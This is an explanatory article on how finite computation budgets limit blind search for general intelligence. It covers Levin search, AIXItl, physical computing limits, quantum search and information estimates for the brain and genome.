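# Search budgets and the difficulty of finding general intelligence

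## What a search budget is and why it might limit AI

A search budget is the total computation available for finding a solution to a problem. In artificial intelligence (AI), the solution may be a program, a neural network, or a policy, which is a rule that picks an agent's actions from what the agent has observed so far. Computation takes time, hardware and electricity, so every budget is finite, which limits the solutions a search can find. This limit has drawn the most attention in the search for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people in virtually every cognitive task. Some writers have used calculations about search to argue that nobody will find such a system, while others have used similar calculations to work out the most computation that finding it could take.

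### Search as proposing, testing and keeping

A search is a loop in which the searcher proposes a candidate, evaluates it, and keeps it if it does well or drops it otherwise. The loop repeats until a candidate is good enough or the budget runs out.

Program writing fits this description. A programmer drafts some code, runs it against tests and keeps the version that passes. A machine could do the same without any skill by generating every possible string of characters in turn and testing each one. In *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"), Husfeldt (2015) describes writing a program as finding its volume in a library of every possible program text, modelled on the library of all possible books in Jorge Luis Borges's story. Most volumes are gibberish. One contains a program that prints a greeting, and another contains Eliza, a program from 1966 that kept up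 a conversation by swapping phrases around. If thinking is a kind of computation, some volume contains a program that answers every question exactly as Einstein would have.

Evolution runs the same loop without a programmer. Mutation produces new genomes, life in some environment tests them, and reproduction keeps the ones that succeed. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) describe arguments from evolution to AI as claims about a space of possible algorithms and how hard it is to search. They note that the difficulty depends on unknown facts about that space, such as whether a search can progress through small improvements.

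Training a neural network is a search in which each candidate is a setting of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts the parameters a little. The description of training as a search is looser here because the usual method also computes from each error which way to shift the parameters, so each evaluation provides much more information than pass or fail. The description still works for counting evaluations.

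The essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* treats building AGI as an optimisation problem. If there is a numerical measure of how intelligent a program is, designing an AGI means finding a program with as high a score as possible.

### Operations, bits and a lock with 40 switches

An operation is whatever step an analysis treats as basic. In AI it is usually the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as a search budget, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a rate. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s supplies about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Estimates in FLOP assume that memory and the speed at which data can move are adequate, but Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*,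 warns that these often run short before arithmetic does.

Bits measure the size of what one is looking for. A bit is one choice between two options, so n bits pick out one possibility among 2ⁿ. The base-2 logarithm, log₂, converts a number of possibilities back into bits by counting how many doublings it takes to reach that number from one. For example, log₂ of 1,024 is 10, log₂ of a million is about 20, and log₂ of a trillion is about 40. Each factor of a thousand adds about ten bits.

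Suppose a combination lock has 40 switches, each either up or down, and opens only when all 40 are right. It has 2⁴⁰ possible settings, about 1.1 trillion. The lock stays just as firmly shut with 39 switches right as with none, so a failed attempt rules out that one setting and gives no hint about the others. Searching without such hints is called blind search. The lock would be far easier to open if it clicked at each correct switch. Adding a forty-first switch doubles the work, because each old setting can now occur with the new switch up or down.

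A machine that tries a billion settings a second can try every setting of the 40-switch lock in about 18 minutes. Each added switch doubles the time, so 41 switches take 37 minutes, 60 take about 37 years, and 80 take about 38 million years. On average, the machine finds the right setting halfway through the list, which saves only as much time as removing one switch. A machine a thousand times faster could open a lock with only ten more switches in the same time.

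Program texts are like the lock if one searches them blindly. Husfeldt considers texts written with 128 possible characters, or seven bits each, and a computer that has performed a billion operations a second since the Big Bang 14 billion years ago. Even at one operation per text, the computer would not yet have checked every text of 13 characters. The program that prints "Hello, world!" has 23. Levin search is more careful than trying texts in order, since it runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones exponentially more time, but its search time still doubles with each additional bit of program length.

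### What running, finding and testing each cost

Estimates of "the computation needed for general intelligence" can refer to running an intelligent system, finding or training one, or simulating the world used to test it. These amounts differ by many orders of magnitude, and people often confuse them.

Carlsmith's report estimates the computing power needed to run a human-level system. He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He concluded that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is under 10%. He calls the numbers back-of-the-envelope. The supercomputer Fugaku already ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, so on his best guess the hardware to run such a system existed then. He says explicitly that this does not mean human-level AI is close,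 because the software might be very hard to create. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) sets that difficulty aside by assuming that someone already knows how to build and train the system, and then asks what running it takes.

Finding the system takes much more computation than running it once, since training means running it over and over. One of Carlsmith's examples is ResNet-152, a network that classifies images. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, and its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played 4.9 million games against itself during training.

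For a system that does not exist yet, the training cost has to come from a model. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for "transformative AI", uses this one:

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the compute needed to run the system for one second of its experience. H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has helped. K × Pᵅ is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires, which grows with the number of parameters, P, at a rate set by the constants K and α. Cotra centres F on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which gives a median training compute between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. Most of that range comes from H, for which she finds anything from one second to several years plausible. So even if we knew exactly how much compute an AGI needs to run, we would know rather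 little about how much it takes to train.

The computation needed to simulate an environment is the easiest of the three to forget. An evolutionary search has to score its candidates, and Shulman and Bostrom observe that scoring typically takes the most computation. Natural selection had a physically realistic world "for free", but a programmer who wants to repeat the process on a computer has to simulate one. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, raises this as an objection to an estimate that counts only the computation inside animals' brains. A neuron's activity depends on input from the environment, so the environment has to be computed too, just as training a Go program requires simulating the board as well as running the network.

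How much computation the environment adds depends on how detailed it must be, and estimates vary widely. Sempere puts the video game Minecraft at about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, two thousand times less than Carlsmith's figure for a single brain. He also cites a supercomputer of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s built to simulate the atmosphere alone. That is sixty times more than one brain, although many simulated creatures could share a world and so divide the computation among them. Shulman and Bostrom judge that simulating an environment accurately down to the microphysics would be utterly infeasible. They also doubt that anyone needs to, and think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Nobody has shown how simple such an environment could be. Sempere reports a rule of thumb from Misha Yagudin, who reviewed his post, that leaving out the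 environment doesn't matter if it adds only 10%, because the model is less precise than that, but is a mistake if it multiplies the total by ten and a disaster if it multiplies it by ten billion.

In a search that tests each candidate separately, if running a candidate takes R FLOP/s, simulating its world takes W FLOP/s, and a fair test lasts T seconds, then one evaluation uses T × (R + W) FLOP. The number of evaluations is the search budget divided by that amount. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for R, a one-day test, and a world that takes no compute to simulate, one evaluation uses nearly 10²⁰ FLOP. A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP then allows only about a million evaluations, roughly the number of blind attempts needed to open a lock with 20 switches.

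### The argument in premises

With these quantities in hand, the argument that a search budget puts general intelligence out of reach is short:

1. A budget of B evaluations tests at most B candidates.
2. A solution takes n bits to specify.
3. Nothing narrows the search: neither prior knowledge nor any failed candidate shows where a solution is more likely to be.
4. n is far larger than log₂ B.
5. Therefore the search will not find the solution.

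The limit of B candidates for B evaluations and the step to the conclusion both follow from counting. If one setting in 2ⁿ is right and nothing favours any setting over another, the chance of finding it within B attempts is at most B/2ⁿ. A billion attempts would open the 40-switch lock about one time in a thousand, and a 100-switch lock about one time in 10²¹. Strictly, the conclusion should read "will almost certainly not find", but the difference hardly matters at such odds.

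That a solution takes n bits is an empirical claim. Suppose ten of the lock's 40 switches connect to nothing. Then 1,024 different settings open it, and the search is only as hard as for a lock with 30 switches. The difficulty depends on the solution density, the fraction of all candidates that are good enough, so n in the argument has to mean the number of bits that must be right, which is minus log₂ of that density. Nobody can measure this number directly for AGI. The claim that nothing narrows the search is also empirical, and it is about the searcher as well as the problem, since it says the searcher neither has nor can gain any usable information. When n is compared with log₂ B, the value of log₂ B follows by arithmetic from the budget and the resources each test uses, but the value of n is only as good as the estimate behind it.

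### Who argues this way, and to what end

Researchers in several fields have made arguments of this kind. Complexity theorists study how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Drawing on their results, Husfeldt says that for many innocent-looking problems, a generation of researchers has found nothing better than exhaustive search. He accepts that a superintelligent program exists somewhere in the library but doubts that anyone will find it. *Computation complexity of AGI design* conjectures that the work of finding the most intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length. Others in the field object to the whole approach. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, wrote that he was annoyed by an essay in which the AI researcher François Chollet used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. The theorem, which Aaronson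 regards as trivial, is that no method beats brute force on random instances of an optimisation problem.

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, claims to prove that learning a model of human cognition from example data is NP-hard unless one makes further assumptions about the class of models, according to a summary in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for language and literature studies. Under the standard conjecture, the work needed to solve an NP-hard problem grows unmanageably as the cases get larger, whatever method is used. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) replies that the proof has a specific flaw and that the opposite claim has not been proved either.

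AI forecasters mostly reverse this reasoning. Cotra's framework, as the research institute Epoch AI describes it, treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress and estimates how much of it training will need. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* states the logic most openly. If computation is the main obstacle, and AI laboratories are not much worse than nature at turning it into intelligence, then the amount nature used to produce human brains is an upper limit on what human-level AI requires, and such AI becomes possible, at the latest, once the laboratories have that much.

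The two uses are vulnerable to opposite mistakes. An argument that a search needs at least a certain amount of computation still holds if it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world, because the true total is then even higher. The same omission undermines a claim that a certain amount would be enough, which is why Sempere's complaint applies to the forecasters. Overlooking a shortcut doesn't affect that claim, but it undermines the argument that the search is hopeless, because the search may need less computation than the argument assumes.

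## How many bits a given budget can search

To be certain of finding the right n-bit string, a blind search must be able to test all 2ⁿ of them. With a budget of B evaluations, n can therefore be at most log₂ B. Testing all the shorter strings as well roughly doubles the work, which lowers the maximum n by about one bit.

Budgets usually come in operations rather than evaluations. If the search budget is C operations and each evaluation takes v of them, then B is C/v and the bound becomes

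n ≤ log₂ C − log₂ v

A test that takes a thousand operations reduces the number of bits a budget can search by ten, and a test that takes a million reduces it by 20. The one-day test based on Carlsmith's figure takes nearly 10²⁰ operations, which reduces the number by 66.

### Budgets converted to bits

The largest training run with a published estimate is still that of Grok 4, a language model from xAI. Epoch AI put it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as of September 2026. Newer models may well have used more. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for what is "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is one person's guess, but the larger figure would raise the bound by only about one bit. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows roughly fivefold a year, which adds only a little over two bits a year.

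Much larger budgets come from biology and physics. Cotra estimates that evolution used about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Bremermann's *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) calculated the most that a computer with the Earth's mass could have processed in the Earth's lifetime. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* did the same for all the matter in the observable universe. For comparison, it also gave a deliberately high estimate of the work done by every computer people had built by about 2001.

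| Budget | Size | Bits, at one operation per test | Bits, at 10²⁰ operations per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 89 | 22 |
| Forum guess for Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 90 | 24 |
| All computers up to about 2001 (Lloyd) | 2 × 10³¹ logic operations | 104 | 38 |
| Evolution (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 136 | 70 |
| Earth-sized computer (Bremermann) | 10⁹³ bits processed | 309 | 243 |
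| Observable universe (Lloyd) | 10¹²⁰ logic operations | 399 | 332 |

The budgets are in different units, and a single FLOP takes many logic operations, but a thousandfold error changes the number of bits in a row by only ten. The universe's budget is more than 10⁹³ times Grok 4's, yet it covers strings only 310 bits longer. In Husfeldt's library, where each character takes seven bits, the universe's budget is enough to check every text of 56 characters but not every text of 57.

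### Where the physical limits come from

A machine has to represent each bit physically, for instance as a hole in a paper tape or a charged spot. Bremermann considered a machine that represents bits with energy levels. Einstein's E = mc² limits a machine of mass m to mc² of energy, which it must divide among its bits. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets the smallest useful share. In the form Bremermann used, measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time Δt of at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant. A bit that must be read within Δt therefore needs at least h/Δt of energy. Dividing mc² into shares of that size gives mc²Δt/h bits in a time Δt, or mc²/h bits per second. For one gram, this is less than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second.

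The Earth's mass is just under 6 × 10²⁷ grams, and Bremermann put its age at up to 10¹⁰ years. Multiplying the mass and age by his limit on bits processed per gram per second gives about 10⁹³ bits. He called the limit a conjecture and admitted that his argument did not cover every complication. He also counted a bit as processed each time it passes through a channel inside the machine, so even reading a candidate uses some of the budget.

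Bremermann's own example is a search over 300 yes-or-no variables, which have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. He wrote that this search is impossible if each combination requires at least one bit of processing, but his figure of 10⁹³ bits for an Earth-sized computer allows about 500 per combination. Reading the variables uses 300 of those, which leaves very little for working out how good the combination is. The practical search limit for such a computer is therefore close to 300 bits, even with an extremely simple test.

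Lloyd started from the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits how fast a physical system can change. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one state to a fully distinguishable one, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Flipping a bit is such a change, so the system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Splitting the energy among parallel components doesn't change this total rate limit, because each component runs proportionately slower.

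For E, Lloyd took the energy of all the matter within the distance that light could have travelled since the Big Bang. If ρ is the density of matter, t the age of the universe and c the speed of light, that region has a volume of about (ct)³ and contains about ρc² × (ct)³ of energy. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ

A density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10¹⁰ years give about 10¹²⁰ operations. Lloyd left out small factors such as 2 and π, so the exponent could be off by one or two, which would change the values in the table by up to seven bits.

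These limits apply to the amount of computation, and they limit search only if the search is blind. *Transcomputational Problems*, an essay on Bremermann's limit, illustrates this with an anecdote from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. His first program was meant to find a route that takes a knight to every square of a chessboard by trying every possible move at each step. After writing it, he realised that it would run for about 10²⁵ years, and he concluded that good hardware needs good algorithms. Bremermann likewise wrote in 1962 that "sheer data processing quantity" would not solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities.

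### Levin search and the price of running time

The log₂ B bound assumes that every candidate takes the same amount of computation to test. Programs can run for a second or forever, and there is no general way to tell in advance which ones will stop. A searcher who tests them one at a time might get stuck on the first one that never does. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, avoids this by dividing running time among the programs.

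Levin search runs in phases, and the total time available doubles with each phase. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes the rule using a probability P that the searcher assigns to each program in advance. In a phase with total time T, each program gets P × T steps. If a program of l bits has probability 2⁻ˡ, it gets 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps in phase k, where T is 2ᵏ. In phase 10, for example, a five-bit program gets 32 steps and a ten-bit program gets one. If no program solves the problem, phase 11 restarts them all with twice as many steps each, and 11-bit programs get their first step.

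A program of l bits that needs t steps succeeds in the first phase k for which 2ᵏ⁻ˡ is at least t, which is phase l + log₂ t, rounded up. Each phase takes twice as long as the one before, so the earlier phases together take about as long as the last one, and the whole search takes a small multiple of 2ˡ × t steps. Schmidhuber includes in t the time to create and test the program as well as run it, so a candidate that is slow to check needs a larger budget.

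The Levin complexity of an object, written Kt, is the smallest value of l + log₂ t among all programs that produce the object, where l is the program's length and t is its running time. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of the shortest such program. A very large object can have a low value on both measures, as a string of a million zeros does. Levin search with a budget of C operations finds objects whose Kt is up to about log₂ C, so the bits in the table cover running time as well as length. With Grok 4's budget of 89 bits, a program that runs for a billion steps uses 30 bits on running time and can be at most about 59 bits long.

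*levin-count-inputs* describes a small demonstration of the method, a search for a program that counts the ones in a string of 100 bits. The search uses only three examples, with 25, 50 and 75 ones. The programming language has eight instructions, so each takes three bits. One solution has five instructions: start the count at zero, mark the start of a loop, read the next bit, add it to the count, and go back to the mark if any input remains. It is 15 bits long and takes 402 steps.

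In phase 23, 15-bit programs get 2⁸ (256) steps, which is too few. In phase 24 they get 512, and the search finds the solution. By then it has tried 770,603 programs and executed about 5.8 million steps, in roughly one second on a laptop. The formula 2ˡ × t gives about 13 million steps, but the search takes fewer because many wrong programs crash or finish early. The solution counted correctly on all 200 new strings in a test.

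The demonstration adapts experiments that Schmidhuber published in 1995 and 1997. According to *levin-count-inputs*, he wanted to find the 100 weights of a very simple neural network, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The network counts ones if every weight equals one. Even if each weight could take only two values, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ settings to search. Schmidhuber instead searched for a program that writes out the weights. His programming language had 13 instructions, and a program of four instructions was enough. He used a version of the method that picks programs at random according to their probability, and it had to try between 10⁵ and 10⁶ programs.

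Both searches succeeded because the answer has a very short description in the chosen language, so the choice of language deserves part of the credit. The language used in the later demonstration has a built-in instruction for looping until the input runs out. Without that instruction, the program would probably be longer, and each additional three-bit instruction makes the search eight times larger.

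### The factor of 2ˡ and Hutter's AIXItl

Theorists call Levin search optimal, and in one sense it is. If some unknown program solves every case of a problem, Levin search takes about 2ˡ times as long as that program, however large the cases get. Computer scientists normally ignore constant factors when they study how running time grows with problem size, though Schmidhuber quotes Levin as saying, "Only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite." The constant factor in Levin search can be larger than any budget in the table.

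The same factor appears in the best-known attempt to define a perfectly general intelligent agent. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines an agent, now known as AIXI, that starts with no knowledge of its environment. It considers every environment that a program could describe, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because its definition involves quantities that no program can compute.

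Hutter constructed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle, with a limit t on time and a limit l on program length. He assumes that some program of at most l bits behaves intelligently enough while using at most t steps for each action. Because that program isn't known in advance, AIXItl runs all programs of up to l bits for t steps each before every action and follows the best recommendation, which takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. Hutter compares the idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of whom eventually produces Shakespeare, and says that the hard part is recognising which output is best. He uses formal proofs about the programs to do this.

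The resulting theorem is that AIXItl is at least as intelligent, by Hutter's measure, as any agent within the limits t and l. But AIXItl itself exceeds those limits, using about 2ˡ times as much computation per action as the agents it matches. If the intelligent program were 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of ordinary text, AIXItl would take around 10³⁰¹ times as long as that program to choose each action. The theorem would hold even if AIXItl could never complete a single action in our universe.

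The constant factor can be made smaller. Schmidhuber describes a later algorithm of Hutter's that is less than five times slower than the best program it can prove correct and fast. But the algorithm must first search through proofs, which adds a fixed delay that may again be huge.

### Conceptual jumps and ordered problems

Another way to reduce the factor of 2ˡ is to make l smaller by reusing what earlier searches found. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of induction, proposed a measure for this. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, defines Solomonoff's conceptual jump size as

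jump size = t / P

The jump size is t/P, where t is the running time of the program that solves the new problem and P is the probability the searcher gave that program beforehand. If P is 2⁻ˡ, the jump size is 2ˡ × t, which is roughly how long Levin search takes. But P can change as the system learns. Once a system has solved a problem, it can treat the solution as a single building block, which makes programs that use it shorter and more probable. So l counts only the bits the new solution needs beyond what the system already knows.

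Suppose a task requires a program of 60 bits. Finding it in one search means testing about 10¹⁸ programs. If a teacher can find two easier intermediate problems, so that each solution adds only 20 bits to the last, the three searches together require testing only about three million. Solomonoff proposed ordered training problems for this reason. He planned to start a system on a small part of English and basic algebra and then move on to harder subjects, keeping each search within the budget.

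Schmidhuber tested the idea with a system called OOPS (Optimal Ordered Problem Solver). It stores each successful program permanently and lets later programs copy and edit it. For every new problem, OOPS spends half its search time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on fresh starts. He first gave it 30 tasks, each of which was to write a number of ones followed by the same number of twos. It then had to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, this takes over a billion moves.

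OOPS solved all 60 tasks in about four days on a personal computer. The program that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks began by raising the probability of the instructions in the earlier ones-and-twos program, which were also useful for the puzzle. This saved about ten bits, since Schmidhuber calculates that it made the search roughly a thousand times faster, taking days instead of years.

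The experiment also suggests that ordering the tasks can only help so much. Solving the first few ones-and-twos tasks did not speed up the search for the general ones-and-twos program. Schmidhuber also calculated that if he had kept only the seven instructions that the puzzle's solution mainly needs, the solution would have had a probability of about 10⁻⁶, compared with about 10⁻¹⁰ after the training. A designer who already knew the answer could thus have saved more bits by choosing the language than OOPS saved by learning. Someone also had to know that the first set of tasks would help with the second.

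Physics still limits how many bits a single search can add. According to Schmidhuber, a computer with the mass of the Sun running at Bremermann's limit might, within a minute, find a program that adds 200 bits to its existing knowledge and takes 10²⁰ steps to run. He expects programs that add 300 bits to stay out of reach for centuries. Gathering more mass helps only slowly, because matter can't travel faster than light.

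### Energy, volume and a limit of about 400 bits

Özkural restates conceptual jump size in physical units, replacing running time with the energy a computation uses or with its volume. He defines volume as the space a computation occupies multiplied by how long it occupies it. If the solution takes energy E to run once, finding it takes between E × 2ᴴ and twice that, where H is the solution's algorithmic entropy, another name for Kolmogorov complexity. The same formula holds with volume in place of energy. He also defines a counterpart of Kt that adds program length to log₂ of the energy used rather than the running time.

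Energy and volume enter these formulas linearly, while H enters as an exponent. Hardware that is a thousand times more energy-efficient can therefore find solutions ten bits longer, the same gain as from hardware that is a thousand times faster. Özkural's formulas assume that every basic operation takes the same energy, and that the computer contains all its own resources, with no power cord or internet connection.

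He then sets the budget at Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations. If running the solution takes a single unit of volume, the search is guaranteed to find it only if H is at most 397.6 bits. This is one bit less than log₂ of 10¹²⁰ because of the factor of two in his bound. Özkural concludes that without prior information, a search is not guaranteed to find anything more complex than about 400 bits. A lucky search could still find a more complex solution. The limit for a guaranteed find is lower when the solution uses more volume, falling to about 331 bits for a solution that uses 10²⁰ units.

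Özkural concludes that incremental learning is essential, since no search could reach complex solutions in a single jump. A more speculative consequence Özkural sees concerns the basic law of physics, which some physicists and computer scientists think might be a very short program. If it is shorter than 400 bits, the universe may have had enough time to discover it by blind search.

### Can the whole universe search 500 bits?

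In *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, Omohundro (2014) uses the same kind of calculation to reassure readers about security. He starts from a later figure of Lloyd's, 10¹²² operations, or roughly 2⁴⁰⁶. Since 2⁵⁰⁰ is far larger, he argues that even a superintelligent AI could not break an encryption system that forces it to try every 500-bit key. The conclusion is sound for an ordinary computer, because the universe could test only about one key in 10²⁸. Omohundro says it also holds if the entire universe is a quantum computer, but that doesn't follow from his numbers.

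A quantum computer can hold a combination of many candidates at once, called a superposition. Grover's algorithm uses this to search an unsorted list. It starts with all candidates equally weighted, and each evaluation shifts a little weight towards the right one, until a measurement almost certainly yields it. *A Review on Quantum Search Algorithms* (Giri and Korepin, 2016) describes the gain as quadratic, meaning the number of evaluations grows with the square root of the number of candidates. The lock with 40 switches would take about a million evaluations instead of a trillion. A 500-bit key would take about 2²⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁷⁵, a tiny fraction of 10¹²².

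Time is a more serious obstacle than the number of operations. Grover's evaluations must run one after another because each acts on the state left by the previous one. Lloyd's earlier paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs as fast as physics allows. Each of its bits can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. Even if an evaluation took no longer than a single flip, one such machine would need about 2 × 10⁵⁶ seconds to find the key, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

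*Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* proves that using S machines in parallel shortens the search only by a factor of √S, which is no better than giving each machine its own share of the keys. A hundred machines are only ten times faster than one. At the laptop's flip rate, finishing within the age of the universe would take about 10⁷⁷ machines, which together would perform about 10¹¹⁴ evaluations. A budget of 10¹²² operations would allow about 10⁸ operations per evaluation.

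A real evaluation also takes longer than one flip. If it requires v operations arranged in d successive steps, each machine completes fewer evaluations and the search needs still more machines. The total number of operations is then about v × d × 10¹¹⁴, so the search is impossible if v × d is greater than about 10⁸. If checking a key took 100,000 operations in 10,000 successive steps, v × d would be 10⁹. Omohundro's conclusion would then hold, but by a factor of ten rather than the 10²⁸ his own comparison suggests.

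It could also fail because denser computers take successive steps faster. According to *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, compressing the laptop until it becomes a black hole would keep its total speed the same but concentrate it on far fewer bits, each flipping about 10³⁴ times a second. With machines that fast, v × d could be as high as 10²³, and the universe could search 500 bits. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, and *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives limits a thousand times stricter than Lloyd's for parallel computation and a billion times stricter for serial computation.

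A blind search for an AI program would be much harder than a search for a key. If each test takes 10²⁰ operations, v alone is far above 10⁸, and if even 10,000 of the steps in each test must be successive, the black-hole computers could not finish the search either. The simplest way to protect keys from search is to make them longer. Beyond about 810 bits, Grover's algorithm needs more evaluations than the universe has operations, no matter how fast each step is.

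## How large and how rare a brain-scale solution is

A blind search that used every operation the universe could have performed would cover about 400 bits. A brain-scale solution, one whose description is about as long as the human brain's, takes far more bits to describe on every measure anyone can calculate. The measures differ by a factor of nearly a million, mainly because some are for an adult brain and others are for the genome it grew from.

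### Synapses, genes and parameters

Neuroscientists think an adult brain stores what it has learned largely in the strengths of its synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. The brain's storage capacity in bits is then the number of synapses times the number of bits each can hold. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites a standard textbook's figure of about 10¹⁴ synapses. Published figures vary widely, and Nowinski's own calculations allow for 30 to 138 billion neurons with 1,000 to 30,000 synapses each.

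The usual estimate of bits per synapse comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), a study of rat brain tissue. A neuron's output fibre sometimes forms two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength. In 17 such pairs, the two sizes typically varied by about 8%, while sizes across the whole sample ranged over a factor of 60. That range has room for about 26 strengths that can be told apart reasonably well, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse. Multiplying by 10¹⁴ synapses gives 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes.

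The tissue came from one part of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed it with a different method and found 24 distinguishable sizes, which hold between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. But *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only five sizes, or two bits, in the nearby dentate gyrus. Applying 4.7 bits to the whole brain is therefore a convenient simplification, although the uncertainty in the number of synapses matters much more.

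The strengths also don't specify which neurons connect to which. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of every synapse's target and strength needs about 41 bits per synapse, or 4 × 10¹⁵ bits in all. Nowinski's estimates for storing the wiring range from about 10¹⁵ to 8 × 10¹⁷ bits. The highest ones include each synapse's position and dimensions, which a working substitute for the brain would hardly need.

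The human genome is much smaller. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. The part that bears on the brain must be smaller still, because many stretches of DNA are repetitive and would compress well, and many others have nothing to do with the brain. But a full description would also have to include some of the machinery of the living cell that reads the genome. These corrections are hard to quantify. Even if only a thousandth of the genome mattered, that would still be six million bits.

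Large artificial neural networks take more bits than the genome but fewer than the brain, while small ones take fewer than either. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) gives a range of a million to a trillion parameters for networks in practice. At 16 bits per parameter, a common storage format, that is 1.6 × 10⁷ to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Developers mostly keep the sizes of the leading models secret, so some may be larger.

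In theory, the most important measure is the length of the shortest program that would perform as well as a human brain, but nobody knows that length. Any working description gives an upper limit, so the genome gives one if we also count what the cell and the environment contribute. We have no comparable way to set a useful lower limit. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given task, and the genome may be far from the shortest.

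| What one measures | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths of all synapses | 10¹⁴ × 4.7 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Strengths and targets of all synapses | 10¹⁴ × 41 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Neural network with a trillion parameters | 10¹² × 16 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Human genome, uncompressed | 3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Shortest program that does as well | none | unknown |
| Longest string a universe-sized budget can search | log₂ 10¹²⁰ | 399 |

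Enumeration could not find any of the measured descriptions within any physical budget. The genome is the shortest of them, and the number of possible genomes of its length has about 1.9 billion digits, while the number of available operations has 121 digits. Enumeration might find the shortest program, but only if that program were shorter than about 400 bits and took very little computation to test.

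### From genome to brain

Evolved information about how to wire a brain has to pass from parent to child through the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019) called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" in *A critique of pure learning*.

Some animals have a genome large enough to list every connection between their neurons, but humans do not. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) compare humans with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table of all the worm's possible connections takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million. The human cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and its wiring would take at least 10¹⁵ bits to specify. Shuvaev and colleagues round the human genome to 10⁹ bits, which is five or six orders of magnitude too small.

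The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring instead of a wiring diagram. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Development applies such rules billions of times, which makes the brain's wiring diagram enormous but adds little to its Kolmogorov complexity, which only chance and experience can greatly increase.

Zador argues that most animal behaviour needs little experience. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind its biological parents dug. Other behaviours combine innate ability and experience. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but what goes on the map depends on where they have been.

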